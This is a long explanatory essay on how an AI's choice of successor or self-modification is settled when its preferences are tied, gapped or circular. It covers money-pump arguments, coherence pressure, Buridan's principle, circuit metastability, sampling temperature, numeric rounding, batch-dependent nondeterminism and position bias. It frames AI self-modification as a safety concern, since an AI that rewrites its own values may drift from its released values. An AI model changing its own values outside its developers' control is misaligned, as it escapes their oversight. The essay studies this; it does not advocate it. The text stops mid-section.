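# When an AI's preferences do not settle how it should change itself: implementation details as tie-breakers

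## Choices about self-modification that preferences leave open

In AI research, self-modification is a change that an agent makes to its own values, instructions or weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training). Building a successor to replace itself also counts. AI safety researchers study such changes because an AI that has rewritten itself a few times may no longer act on the values it had on release. A natural way to forecast the outcome is to look at the agent's current preferences. If it prefers one version of itself to every other available version, it will presumably change into that version and stay that way.

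The forecast fails when a choice is *undetermined*, meaning that the agent's preferences do not single out one option. The agent may rank two possible successors equally or have no ranking of them. Its preferences may also be circular, so that whichever version it considers, it prefers another. When offered a change, the agent still accepts, refuses, or does nothing until the offer lapses. This response is its *verdict*. In an undetermined choice, the *tie-breaker* is whatever feature of the mechanism or the situation fixes the verdict.

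### Three options

Suppose an AI model can either stay as it is (K, for "keep") or become one of two successors. Successor A puts honesty before kindness, and successor B does the reverse. The two usually behave alike, but they differ when, for example, a user asks for an opinion on a first novel that is not very good. A tells the user so, while B says something gentle and leaves out the rest. K has no fixed policy about novels and responds sometimes like A and sometimes like B.

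Philosophers usually define preference terms using a single relation, "at least as preferred as", written ≽. Johan Gustafsson does this in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book about what preferences a rational agent can have. The model *prefers* A to B if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is *indifferent* between them if both hold, and has a *preference gap* between them if neither holds. In a *preference cycle*, the model prefers A to B, B to K, and K to A.

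The gap belongs on this list separately from the tie. A model with a gap between A and B still has to choose, and choosing A on some occasions and B on others does not necessarily make it indifferent. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on what arguments about rationality can establish about advanced AI, argues that an agent can choose arbitrarily across a gap as easily as across a tie, so an arbitrary choice does not show which of the two it has.

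The way developers collect training data hides the difference further. They tune models on records of people comparing two answers, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that raters generally have to name a winner. A rater who can't rank the two answers therefore produces the same record as one who prefers the winner, and a perfectly rational rater may look erratic.

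### The small-improvement test

Slightly improving one of two options can show whether the model's preferences contain a tie or a gap. Suppose A+ is successor A with a minor extra that the model values, such as a modest gain in speed. If the model was indifferent between A and B, it will prefer A+ to B, because improving one of two equally valued options breaks the tie. If it still does not prefer A+ to B, it had a gap. The test also works by making A slightly worse.

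*There are no coherence theorems* illustrates indifference with two pots of ten dollar bills. If one bill is added to either pot, the agent prefers that pot. The essay illustrates a preferential gap with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may not make the agent prefer it, though a large enough addition could. Any improvement, however small, breaks indifference, whereas a gap survives at least some improvements. One small improvement that creates no preference is therefore enough to establish a gap. A small improvement that does create a preference is weaker evidence of indifference, because it may still have been large enough to overcome a gap.

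Without the test, the distinction between ties and gaps would have no practical content. Gustafsson observes that relabelling all of a perfectly orderly agent's ties as gaps would make the agent no easier to exploit. He stipulates that a gap must remain when an option is made worse by some small amount.

The idea predates the debate about AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The encyclopedia's main illustration comes from Joseph Raz, who imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, yet slightly improving the legal career does not make it better than the musical one.

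Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Some think that one career is better but the person cannot tell which. John Broome and others think that it is vague which is better, and Ruth Chang thinks that the two careers are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. These disputes are mostly about the value of the options, not about anyone's preferences, but the model could also fail to work out which successor its values favour. More thought might then settle the matter, whereas it would not if the model had a real gap in its preferences.

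### The circle, and the case for consolidation

Even capable agents can easily end up with circular preferences. In Gustafsson's example, a drinker compares cups of coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. The drinker cannot taste a difference of one lump, and prefers less sugar when two cups taste the same. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two and two to three, but can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three.

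The model's preferences could form a cycle in a similar way. Suppose it compares the two successors by honesty, and A is more honest than B. When it compares a successor with its present self, K, it thinks about how its users would fare and judges by kindness. B is kinder than K, and K is kinder than A. So the model prefers A to B, B to K, and K to A.

A common rule of choice allows an option only if the agent prefers no other available option to it. If the model has a tie or a gap between A and B and prefers both to K, the rule allows both A and B but doesn't select between them. If the model's preferences form the cycle, the rule allows none of the options.

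Many writers expect that an advanced agent would not stay in this condition for long. *Consolidation* is the process by which an agent with conflicting or incomplete preferences comes to have a more unified set, and the classic reason to expect it is the money pump. Suppose the model has a booking for its next update, and the booking says K, no change. The model prefers B to K, so it pays a penny to switch the booking to B. It prefers A to B, so it pays another penny and switches to A. It prefers K to A, and a third penny takes it back to K. The booking is what it was at the start and the model is three pennies poorer. (The trades have to be over bookings. Gustafsson's argument holds the agent's preferences fixed throughout, and a model that had actually become B would meet the next offer with B's preferences.)

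A model that foresaw all three offers could escape by stopping at B. Gustafsson prevents this by changing the order of the offers. The seller first offers to let the model keep K and to make no further offers, in exchange for a penny. If the model declines, the seller offers A, and if it declines that too, B. The model reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take B rather than keep K. The middle offer is therefore a choice between A and B, and the model would take A. That makes the first offer a choice between A and K minus a penny. The model prefers K to A by more than a penny, so it pays, although it could have kept K for nothing by refusing every offer.

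Gaps are harder to exploit than cycles. Suppose the model has a gap between A and B, and a seller moves its booking from A to B and then from B to a slightly worse version of A. The model ends up worse off, but its preferences did not require it to accept either trade. *There are no coherence theorems* proposes a policy that prevents this loss: never choose an option if the agent prefers one it has already turned down. The policy never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that the agent knows what offers are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive preferences (if it prefers one option to a second and the second to a third, it also prefers the first to the third). Gustafsson still holds that gaps are irrational, because in his view a sequence of choices cannot be irrational unless some choice in it is. But that argument is about what rationality requires, and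 a forecaster needs to know what an AI will do. An AI that can follow the policy is at little risk of being exploited through its gaps, so the money pump is a much better reason to expect cycles to disappear than to expect gaps to.

### Grace's objection

In *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?*, Katja Grace, who has written on the subject for the research organisation AI Impacts, asks how the three lost pennies look to the agent that lost them. She grants that losing money for nothing is bad by the standards of an agent with consistent preferences, but the model in the example does not have consistent preferences. It lost its pennies only because it judged each trade to be worth more than a penny, and it still holds those judgements. Its preferences support describing the round trip either as three pennies thrown away or as three improvements bought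 for a penny each, so it is unclear why the model should reform because of the first description and ignore the second.

She illustrates the point with an agent that is indifferent between an apple and one dollar but also, inconsistently, between an apple and two dollars. The agent is therefore willing to sell an apple for one dollar and buy it back for two, losing a dollar. It is equally willing to buy an apple for one dollar and sell it for two, gaining a dollar.

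The agent can reach any combination of apples and dollars through these trades. To change its holdings by *x* apples and *y* dollars, it buys 2*x* + *y* apples at one dollar each and −(*x* + *y*) apples at two dollars each, where a negative purchase is a sale. In one of Grace's examples, four apples are equivalent to one apple and two dollars, because the agent can sell all four for a dollar each and then buy one back for two dollars. The agent is indifferent to every trade, which implies that it is indifferent between any two combinations of apples and dollars.

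The inconsistency spreads to whatever else the agent trades. If a loaf of bread is worth two dollars, it is worth both one apple and two apples. Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. She is not sure the inconsistency always spreads that far, and one reader replied that an agent might limit it by refusing to trade sacred things for ordinary ones.

The agent can judge, on the same evidence, that it would be better to become more coherent and also that it would be better to become less coherent.

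Slightly incoherent people do not seem to regard everything as equally good, and Grace's impression is that they become more coherent over time, so she does not conclude that agents drift at random. She lacks an explanation of why people become more coherent that would also cover AI minds very different from human ones.

Another reader argued that someone going round a money pump will eventually compare the present with three steps ago and notice that they have only lost money. The reader added that a habit of spotting conflicts between preferences tends to stick because it helps to satisfy all of them. This reply is good but incomplete. The model does prefer K to K minus three pennies, and nothing in its cycle contradicts that preference. But the reader based the account on how human brains seem to work, and a model might never make the backward comparison. Even if it does, it learns only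 that it should stop paying, which it can do by refusing the next trade.

Suppose the model goes further and decides to break the circle, which means it has to give up one of its three preferences. If it gives up K over A, the other two put A first, then B, then K. If it gives up A over B, the order is B, K, A. If it gives up B over K, the order is K, A, B. Each repair removes only one preference and leaves the model consistent, but each puts a different option first. If the preferences had strengths, the model could drop the weakest, but they are only comparisons between pairs.

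### How strong is the pressure?

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Grace, describes the money pump as the source of a "coherence pressure" on minds. An agent left to itself will respond to this pressure only if it can detect the inconsistency, the realistic chance of loss is large enough to be worth its attention, the prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent, and it can alter its own preferences. Detecting the inconsistency may be hard if the agent's preferences are not written down anywhere it can inspect, and Grace's agent might conclude that losing money is fine instead of becoming coherent. A self-modifying AI can alter its own preferences by definition, but whether it meets the other conditions is open. The page also allows that the pressure may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

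Pressure toward coherence can also come from outside the AI. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, adds that developers have their own reasons to build coherent systems, and that coherent agents may have some advantage over incoherent rivals. But she also points out that people still give inconsistent answers in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, after hundreds of thousands of years in which the pressure could have acted on them.

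Other writers expect more coherence. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* says that sufficiently strong and general optimisation should remove any incoherence that a human could predict in advance. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* allows that a machine might still cycle through options in ways too intricate for people to notice, in which case people may as well treat it as having one consistent preference ordering. A cycle through K, A and B is very easy to notice, so on this view a powerful agent should not have it.

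Even if that is right and the cycle goes, the prediction does not include an ordering. Grace guesses that reformed agents will resemble their former selves with less internal conflict. She imagines a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. After reform, she thinks, it will probably value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones, and is much less likely to end up wanting to ride a dolphin. The claim about the dolphin seems plausible, but eleven and fourteen were also in the range, and nothing in the creature's original preferences favours twelve over either of them. In a footnote, Grace doubts that there is a well-defined right way to correct one's own incoherent preferences, and suggests that there may be little more to say than that what an agent does will depend on its design. The model with options K, A and B is in the same position,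 except that its candidates are sets of values instead of exchange rates.

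## How a system acts without a deciding preference: defaults, sampling and hardware

If the model's preferences do not select K, A or B, something else presumably will, because the model runs on a physical machine, and machines do not usually stop for lack of a reason to choose one option over another. This assumption is nearly right, but it has an exception, so somebody has to specify what happens when no decision arrives.

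### Buridan's ass

In a problem named after the fourteenth-century French philosopher Jean Buridan, an ass stands halfway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to choose either one. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport argued in *Buridan's Principle* (1984) that a real ass could starve, contrary to the usual reply that it would simply eat. His argument does not depend on what the ass has reason to do.

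Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and the ass starts at a point *x* from 0 to 1. Its position after a fixed time *t* is *f*(*x*). If an ass that reaches a bale stays there, then *f*(0) = 0 and *f*(1) = 1. The main assumption is that *f* is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the starting point makes only a small change in the later position. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 passes through every value in between, so from some starting points the ass is still between the bales at time *t*. These starting points fill a range of some width, because an ass that starts very close to one of them also ends up between the bales. The argument works for any *t*, including one long enough for the ass to starve.

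No mechanism can guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time based on a continuously varying input. Lamport's modern example is a driver who reaches a railway crossing shortly before a train. The driver crosses if he arrives early enough and waits if he arrives late enough, so some arrival times in between leave the car on the track when the train comes.

The common suggestion that the driver should stop whenever he can't decide leaves the same problem, because he then has to decide whether he can decide. Another suggestion is that noise will break the tie, just as small vibrations knock a balanced ball off a knife edge. Lamport accepts that noise makes it impossible to starve an ass on purpose, but says it could still starve by accident, because vibrations are as likely to keep a randomly placed ball from falling as to make it fall.

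The driver could also decide in advance to always wait for the train. Lamport thinks this is impractical, because nobody will wait at a crossing for an hour. It is practical for an AI that is offered self-modifications, since a developer can program the AI to refuse all of them. But then the developer has made the choice, and the AI's preferences have no effect on it even when they clearly favour one option.

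### How long a circuit can hesitate

Real asses do not die this way because the range of fatal starting points is extremely narrow. Engineers can calculate how narrow the equivalent range is in an electronic circuit. A latch is a circuit that stores one bit as a pair of voltages, one high and one low, and each side pushes the other the opposite way. If an incoming signal changes just as the latch reads it, both voltages can end up about halfway, representing neither 0 nor 1. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, compares this state to a golf ball resting on top of a bump between two hollows.

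The difference *V* between the two voltages then grows at a rate proportional to its size, so *V* = *V*₀e^(*t*/τ), where *V*₀ is the starting difference and τ is a constant that depends on the circuit. The latch has decided once the difference reaches some level *V*₁, which takes τ ln(*V*₁/*V*₀). It would never decide if *V*₀ were exactly zero. The latch is still undecided at time *t* only if the starting difference was below *V*₁e^(−*t*/τ). If every starting difference up to *V*₁ is equally likely, the probability that it is still undecided is e^(−*t*/τ).

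The probability falls very quickly. In one of Ginosar's examples, τ is 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and the latch enters the halfway state two million times a second. If the circuit gives it a billionth of a second to settle, which is 100 times τ, a failure happens about once in 4 × 10²⁹ years. But in a hot circuit with a low supply voltage, where τ is ten times longer, failures can happen about once a minute. Lamport thinks some early computers probably failed once or twice a week before their designers understood the problem.

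A well-designed machine therefore almost always decides, and does so quickly. The outcome depends on the exact timing of the signal and on thermal noise in the circuit, so two circuits can settle the same signal differently. Ginosar describes a spacecraft whose power supply burned out during ground tests because contradictory results of this kind had switched on too many units at once.

Most of what a computer does avoids the problem, because the bits in its memory have voltages in one of two separate ranges, and a program that tests them has no halfway inputs to deal with. Lamport points out that the problem arises where the computer receives signals from devices that do not share its clock or converts a continuous signal into digits. A language model choosing its next word compares numbers already in memory, which takes a fixed time. However, a computer can store only finitely many different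 numbers, so two options can easily have exactly the same score. The computer needs a rule for such ties, though it doesn't hesitate over them as Buridan's ass would.

### Defaults

An AI can also fail to reach a verdict because its preferences are circular. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that it prefers A to B, B to K, and K to A. It deliberates by keeping a current favourite and replacing it with any option it prefers. Starting from K, it moves to B, then to A, then back to K, and it would repeat this cycle forever unless the program stopped it. The favourite is B after ten replacements, A after eleven, and K after twelve. A programmer who set the limit at ten only because it is a round number would therefore have determined the AI's successor.

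The program might instead ignore an unfinished deliberation and apply a *default*, which is what happens if the agent does nothing, refuses or runs out of time. The obvious default is that the model stays as it is, but other defaults are possible. One update procedure might install A only if the model consents, while another might install A at noon unless the model objects. A model that has no preference between K and A, and therefore says nothing, remains K under the first procedure and becomes A under the second, even though its preferences are the same in both cases.

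A default has much less influence on a model with a preference, since a model that prefers K to A can object before noon. If the model ranks the two options equally, a small improvement to the other option is enough to make it object, but if its preferences have a gap, the default may stand despite that improvement.

Developers settle many such details without thinking of them as choices about values, such as how long an offer stays open and what the program does with an answer it can't interpret. Language models also usually have an output limit, and a model that is still weighing two successors when it reaches the limit has not chosen between them.

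### From scores to a verdict

When a language model does answer, it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, the *logit*, and software then turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The standard formula, as it appears in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024), is

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

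where *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i* and *T* is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model outputs tokens other than the highest-scoring one.

Suppose the model has to name a successor, and that only the tokens "A" and "B" have any real chance. Let *d* be A's logit minus B's. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by A's term gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

The probability depends only on the ratio of *d* to *T*. The table shows how often the model would answer A if A's logit were slightly higher than B's, equal to it, or slightly lower.

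| Temperature | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0 | *d* = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 50% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 50% | 26.9% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 50% | 0.005% |

At a temperature of 1, a logit lead of 0.1 for A over B is hardly distinguishable from a coin toss, and someone who asked the question a hundred times would probably conclude that the model had no preference. At 0.01, the same model would almost certainly answer A all hundred times and seem to have a firm preference. The only difference is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can change between requests. At low temperatures, a shift of 0.2 in the logits is also enough to change the answer from almost always A to almost always B.

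The logits do not show whether the model has a preference gap, because any two logits are either equal or one is higher, even when the model has a gap. The software therefore outputs a token as it would for any other model.

### Rounding

At a temperature of 0 the formula would require dividing by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit instead, which engineers call greedy decoding. This removes the sampler's randomness but not other sources of variation, so it doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are repeatable, although many people assume it does.

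Rounding can erase a small difference between two options' logits. Many language models run in a number format called BF16, which stores each number in 16 bits and uses only seven of them for the binary digits after the leading 1. Between 16 and 32, the numbers that BF16 can represent are 0.125 apart, such as 20, 20.125 and 20.25. If the exact logits are 20.00 for option A and 20.05 for option B, both are rounded to 20.00 and the options are tied.

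When tokens tie for the highest score, the order in which the routine scans them determines which one it picks. A routine that replaces the current leader only when it finds a strictly higher score will pick the first of the tied tokens. If it also replaces the leader when the scores are equal, it will pick the last. The developers fixed each token's position in the list when they built the model's vocabulary, so the choice depends on a numbering that had nothing to do with successors.

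FP16, another 16-bit format, keeps ten bits for the digits and can represent numbers 0.015625 apart in the same range. It stores 20.05 as about 20.047, so the model chooses B. The same model on the same chip could therefore choose A in one format and B in the other.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same prompts at temperature 0, once in BF16 and once in FP16. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different texts. They examined one small model, TinyLlama, more closely on 100 school mathematics problems. Its texts differed on 59 problems, and on 30 of those the two leading tokens had exactly equal BF16 scores at the point where the texts diverged. This suggests that exact ties are common in practice.

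Du and colleagues tried a uniform rule for ties, treating nearly equal scores as equal and always taking the lower-numbered token, but the two formats still agreed on only 41 of the 100 problems. The formats often produce different scores, so a tie in one may not be a tie in the other.

### The order of addition

In ordinary arithmetic (*a* + *b*) + *c* equals *a* + (*b* + *c*), but the results can differ if a computer rounds after each step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, where the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If the computer instead adds them to 1 one at a time, each sum rounds back down to 1.

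A language model computes its logits from a very large number of such sums. Yuan and colleagues suggested that the order of addition varies because many parts of a chip work in parallel and are scheduled differently from run to run. Horace He corrected this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. He multiplied the same two large matrices a thousand times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time. Some operations on these chips do depend on which part finishes first, but a language model normally uses none of them when it generates text.

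The order of addition can change because of other users' requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and its software picks a fast way of doing the sums for a batch of that size. With many requests, each core can take one request and add up its hundred numbers in sequence. With only a few, most cores would be idle, so the software might split the hundred numbers into five groups of twenty and combine the subtotals. Each method gives the same result every time, but the two can round differently. The answer a user gets may therefore depend on how busy the server is, which the user can't control.

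If A and B have nearly equal logits, the values an AI ends up with could depend on something as arbitrary as server load, meaning how many other people happen to send a request in the same fraction of a second.

### How often the answers change

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight gave it as New York City. The company then replaced the routines for adding numbers with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all thousand texts were identical.

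This is convincing evidence that batch size caused the variation. The fix slows the software. In a separate speed test, a set of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better of two versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, built on the same method. The verdict is just as arbitrary after the fix, because the software uses one fixed order of addition and a different one might have rounded a near-tie the other way. A model that narrowly favoured A would then output A in all of a thousand runs on one version of the software and B in all of them on another.

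Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware. They ran four models at temperature 0 on mathematics and programming problems in 12 settings, which combined two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. One model was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In BF16, its accuracy on one set of competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the settings. In FP32, a 32-bit format that rounds far less, the deviation was zero. On the other problems, FP32 reduced the variation to a fraction of a point.

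The same DeepSeek model's answers also varied in length, with a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens on the competition problems. The researchers cut off its answers at 32,768 tokens. A model that reasons at length about a self-modification might therefore finish on one machine but reach the token limit on another, so the hardware would determine whether the default applies.

Differences between individual chips of the same type seem to matter little. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical outputs from different machines with the same type of chip, and attributes the variation to software and to how each type of chip arranges its calculations. Sending requests one at a time does not remove all variation. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), researchers sent every request alone and still got different answers depending on whether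 the server had saved its work on the beginning of the prompt from an earlier request. Reusing saved work changes how many tokens the server processes at once, which changes the order in which it adds numbers.

*Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical AI agents, is more relevant because it measured decisions, not just wording. It reports that at temperature 0, its measure of instability fell to zero for three of the four models the researchers ran themselves. The measure was 0.027 for the fourth and 0.023 for a model they reached through a commercial service. Temperature 0 evidently helps a lot when a model runs on a dedicated machine, but gives less assurance on a shared server.

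### Near-ties and clear leads

Batch size changes which token a model picks only if the leading tokens have close logits. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model in FP16 on the same texts, alone and in batches of 32, and compared its top choice at 32,640 points. The choice changed at 62 of them (0.19%). The two leading logits differed by less than 0.05 at all 62, but at only 4.3% of the points overall.

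In a comparison of number formats on a single chip, the choice changed 320 times in BF16, 45 times in FP16 and never in FP32. Text length also mattered. In one BF16 test, batching changed none of the logit gaps in texts of 512 tokens. At 384 tokens, it had no effect in batches of 32 but changed about 54% of the gaps in batches of 8 or 16. Someone who tested only 512-token texts would have wrongly concluded that batch size has no effect.

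A rate of 0.19% may be negligible for a one-word answer, but a model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering has 1,000 opportunities for a change. If changes occurred independently at that rate, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, so later tokens may differ for reasons unrelated to rounding.

A model often reaches the same conclusion even when its text differs. In Du and colleagues' comparison of formats, TinyLlama produced identical texts on 41% of the mathematics problems but the same final answer on 58%. On programming problems, a larger model's two versions had the same outcome 97.6% of the time, although only 26.2% of the texts matched. Choices between successors would probably be less stable. Two differently worded programs can both work because the task determines what counts as working. If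 the model has no preference between A and B, it has no comparable standard to bring its reasoning back to A after it drifts toward B.

Averages can also hide the changes. On another set of 100 mathematics problems, a model got 27 right in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but 19 answers switched between right and wrong. A developer who knew only that a model accepts about half of the offers it receives would not notice if a change of format changed which offers it accepted.

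### Partial remedies

In Du and colleagues' study, running everything in FP32 made the two sets of outputs agree completely, but it takes about twice the memory. They also tested a less demanding method, which recomputed the model's last layer in FP32 before choosing a token whenever the two highest logits were less than 0.001 apart. For TinyLlama, this raised agreement on the mathematics problems from 41% to 63% and slowed the model by less than 4%. This method can't undo rounding errors from earlier layers, and in their tests the benefit was gone at a batch size of eight. Recomputing the last layer at every token gave 60% agreement and took about two and a half times as long.

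Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to reduce near-ties by adding a training penalty when a model's two leading logits were too close. This reduced the number of changed tokens by 35% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The penalty favours whichever token is already ahead, even if it is the wrong one. For mathematics, this is a modest trade-off. But the same training could turn a model's negligible lead for A over B into a firm choice without giving the model any reason to choose A.

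Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that repeatable outputs are the wrong goal, because a language model is a probability distribution over answers and keeping only one answer per prompt conceals rare but dangerous behaviour. Their objection is reasonable for anyone who wants to predict a self-modification, since the outputs of a fully repeatable system that answers A every time don't show that B was 0.05 behind. But a developer who can read the logits can fix the order of addition to make the outputs repeatable and still see how close the choice was.

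None of these experiments asked a model whether to change itself or which successor to become. They show that rounding and server load can settle a near-tie, and it would be surprising if questions about successors were an exception, but they didn't measure how often such questions produce near-ties. A model with no preference between A and B might still give A a lead of 3 in the logits, and would then answer A about 95% of the time at a temperature of 1. Rounding would be very unlikely to reverse a lead that large. The tie-breaker would be whatever produced the lead, which could be that the prompt listed A first.

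## Order of options, and how to tell a tie-break from a preference

Language models often favour one position in a list regardless of what is there. If a model is offered two successors and answers "A", it may be choosing successor A or merely the first position. Asking again with the successors swapped can show which.

### The swap test

Let *s*₁ be the log-odds that the model takes the first slot when A is in it, and *s*₂ the log-odds when B is in it. These log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first slot's probability to the second's, so zero means an even chance and a positive number means the model is more likely to take the first slot. At a temperature of 1, they equal the first slot's logit minus the second's.

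Suppose that two influences add up to produce these numbers. The *position effect* favours the first slot by the same amount in both orders. The *content signal* favours A wherever it appears, so it raises *s*₁ and lowers *s*₂:

*s*₁ = position effect + content signal

*s*₂ = position effect − content signal

Solving the two equations gives

content signal = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / 2

position effect = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / 2

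If A leads by 3 when it comes first, and B leads by 2 when it comes first, the content signal is 0.5 in A's favor and the position effect is 2.5, so most of A's 3-point lead came from being listed first.

A choice is *position-determined* when the model picks the same slot in both orders. At temperature 0, this happens whenever the position effect is larger in magnitude than the content signal. The table uses an invented position effect of 2.5 and compares two content signals. The letters are the model's answers at temperature 0, and the percentages are how often it would give those answers at temperature 1.

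| Content signal | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | Answer with A first | Answer with B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 4.3 | 0.7 | A (98.7%) | B (66.8%) |
| 6.1 | 8.6 | −3.6 | A (99.98%) | A (97.3%) |

The model in the first row does prefer A. Without the position effect, its content signal of 1.8 would make it answer A about 86% of the time at temperature 1. Position determines its choice because the position effect is stronger than this preference.

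A developer who can't read the logits can estimate *s*₁ and *s*₂ by asking many times in each order. Shuffling the order and counting only the totals can hide a position effect. A model with a position effect of 2.5 and no content signal picks the first option 92% of the time, but over many shuffled prompts it picks A and B equally often. Its choices then look random, even though anyone who always lists A first will nearly always get A.

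*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case like this in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model was offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the earlier payment could meet. It chose the later payment between 47% and 53% of the time because it was following the position of the options, not because it was wavering. This question had a right answer, so choosing by position can also mean that a model failed to work something out.

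### Portfolios

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how an option's position increasingly determines the choice as a preference weakens. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. For the seven models with public weights, the researchers read the logits directly. For the five commercial models, they mostly estimated probabilities from repeated answers.

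They summarised each model's preferences with the formula

*V* = *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²)

where *μ* is the expected return, *σ* is the standard deviation, both in percent, and *β* measures how much the model dislikes risk. Take a portfolio with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another with 12% and 35%. The second is worth 4 − 905*β* more than the first, so it is better if *β* is below about 0.0044 and worse if *β* is above that. All twelve models disliked risk, but by different amounts. The formula predicts that Qwen3 14B, with a *β* of 0.0033, will choose the riskier portfolio and that Gemma 2, with 0.0079, will choose the safer one.

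Buchanan and Foster then counted how often position determined the choice for the seven models with public weights, across three kinds of pair with 1,260 comparisons of each kind.

| Pair of portfolios | Position-determined choices | Average size of content signal |
|---|---|---|
| One has a higher return and less risk | 0% | 6.1 |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Equal in utility | 42% | 1.8 |

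The models, instructions and labels were the same throughout, and only the options changed. Because the researchers read the logits, random sampling could not make a choice look position-determined. The result is therefore good evidence that position determines the choice more often as the preference weakens. The rate of position-determined choices on the equal pairs ranged from 27% for Gemma 2 to 59% for the larger of two Llama 3.1 models.

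The 42% figure probably understates the effect of order in an exact tie. The portfolios in the last row were equal according to a formula, but a content signal of 1.8 shows that the models usually still favoured one of them. When Buchanan and Foster put the same portfolio in both slots, nine of the twelve models took their favoured slot more than 95% of the time on average. The researchers say that this does no economic harm, because the portfolios are identical, and that models show the bias only in such cases. Their own figure of 14% for trade-offs contradicts the second claim.

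Apart from the effect of position, the models chose consistently. All twelve preferred one portfolio to another when it had both a higher return and less risk. After the researchers corrected for position, eleven of the twelve had transitive preferences in at least 95% of the tests, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did in 86%.

The strength of their preferences was much less stable. Adding a third portfolio worse than both others changed the odds between those two for every model, though it should not have. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.92 down to 0.12 for Gemma 4. A shift of about 2.7 in the log-odds would produce a score of 0.12. If choices between successors behave the same way, adding an obviously bad successor C could reverse a close choice between A and B.

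The study did not test choices between successors, so its percentages may not carry over to them. A portfolio consists of two numbers that a model can compare directly, whereas a description of a successor's values might take a page. The position effect also varies with the question. Qwen3 8B favoured the first slot by 0.30 on average in one set of portfolios and the second slot by 0.97 in another. A developer would therefore have to measure the effect on the actual choice between successors.

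### Training a preference into the model

Buchanan and Foster also trained the smaller Llama 3.1, which had a *β* of 0.0091 before training, to have a particular attitude to risk. They chose a target *β*, used it to calculate the utility difference for each training pair, and adjusted the model's weights to bring its logit difference close to a multiple of that utility difference.

The two targets were 0.0001, which makes a model almost neutral about risk, and 0.0045. On portfolio pairs the models had not seen in training, the researchers estimated values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors both lie slightly outside. The estimates are still close enough to the targets for most purposes.

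Training the preference alone did not remove the position effect. In an earlier attempt at the near-neutral target, the model chose the first slot 57% of the time when the portfolios were identical. The final version included penalties for favouring a slot, including one on the sum of *s*₁ and *s*₂ (twice the position effect), after which the share fell to 50%. The other model also came to choose the two slots almost equally often, but about 4% of its preferences in the transitivity test were circular after training, up from under 1% before.

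A developer who knows which successor a model should prefer could use the same method to make it prefer A to B. Penalising only the position effect would leave a close choice to some other tie-breaker, such as the sampler or rounding, without giving the model a preference.

### Position effects in other choices

Position also matters when models compare pieces of writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues on "AI–AI bias". Models in that experiment chose between two descriptions of the same product, academic paper or film, one written by a person and one by an AI, and tended to prefer the AI's.

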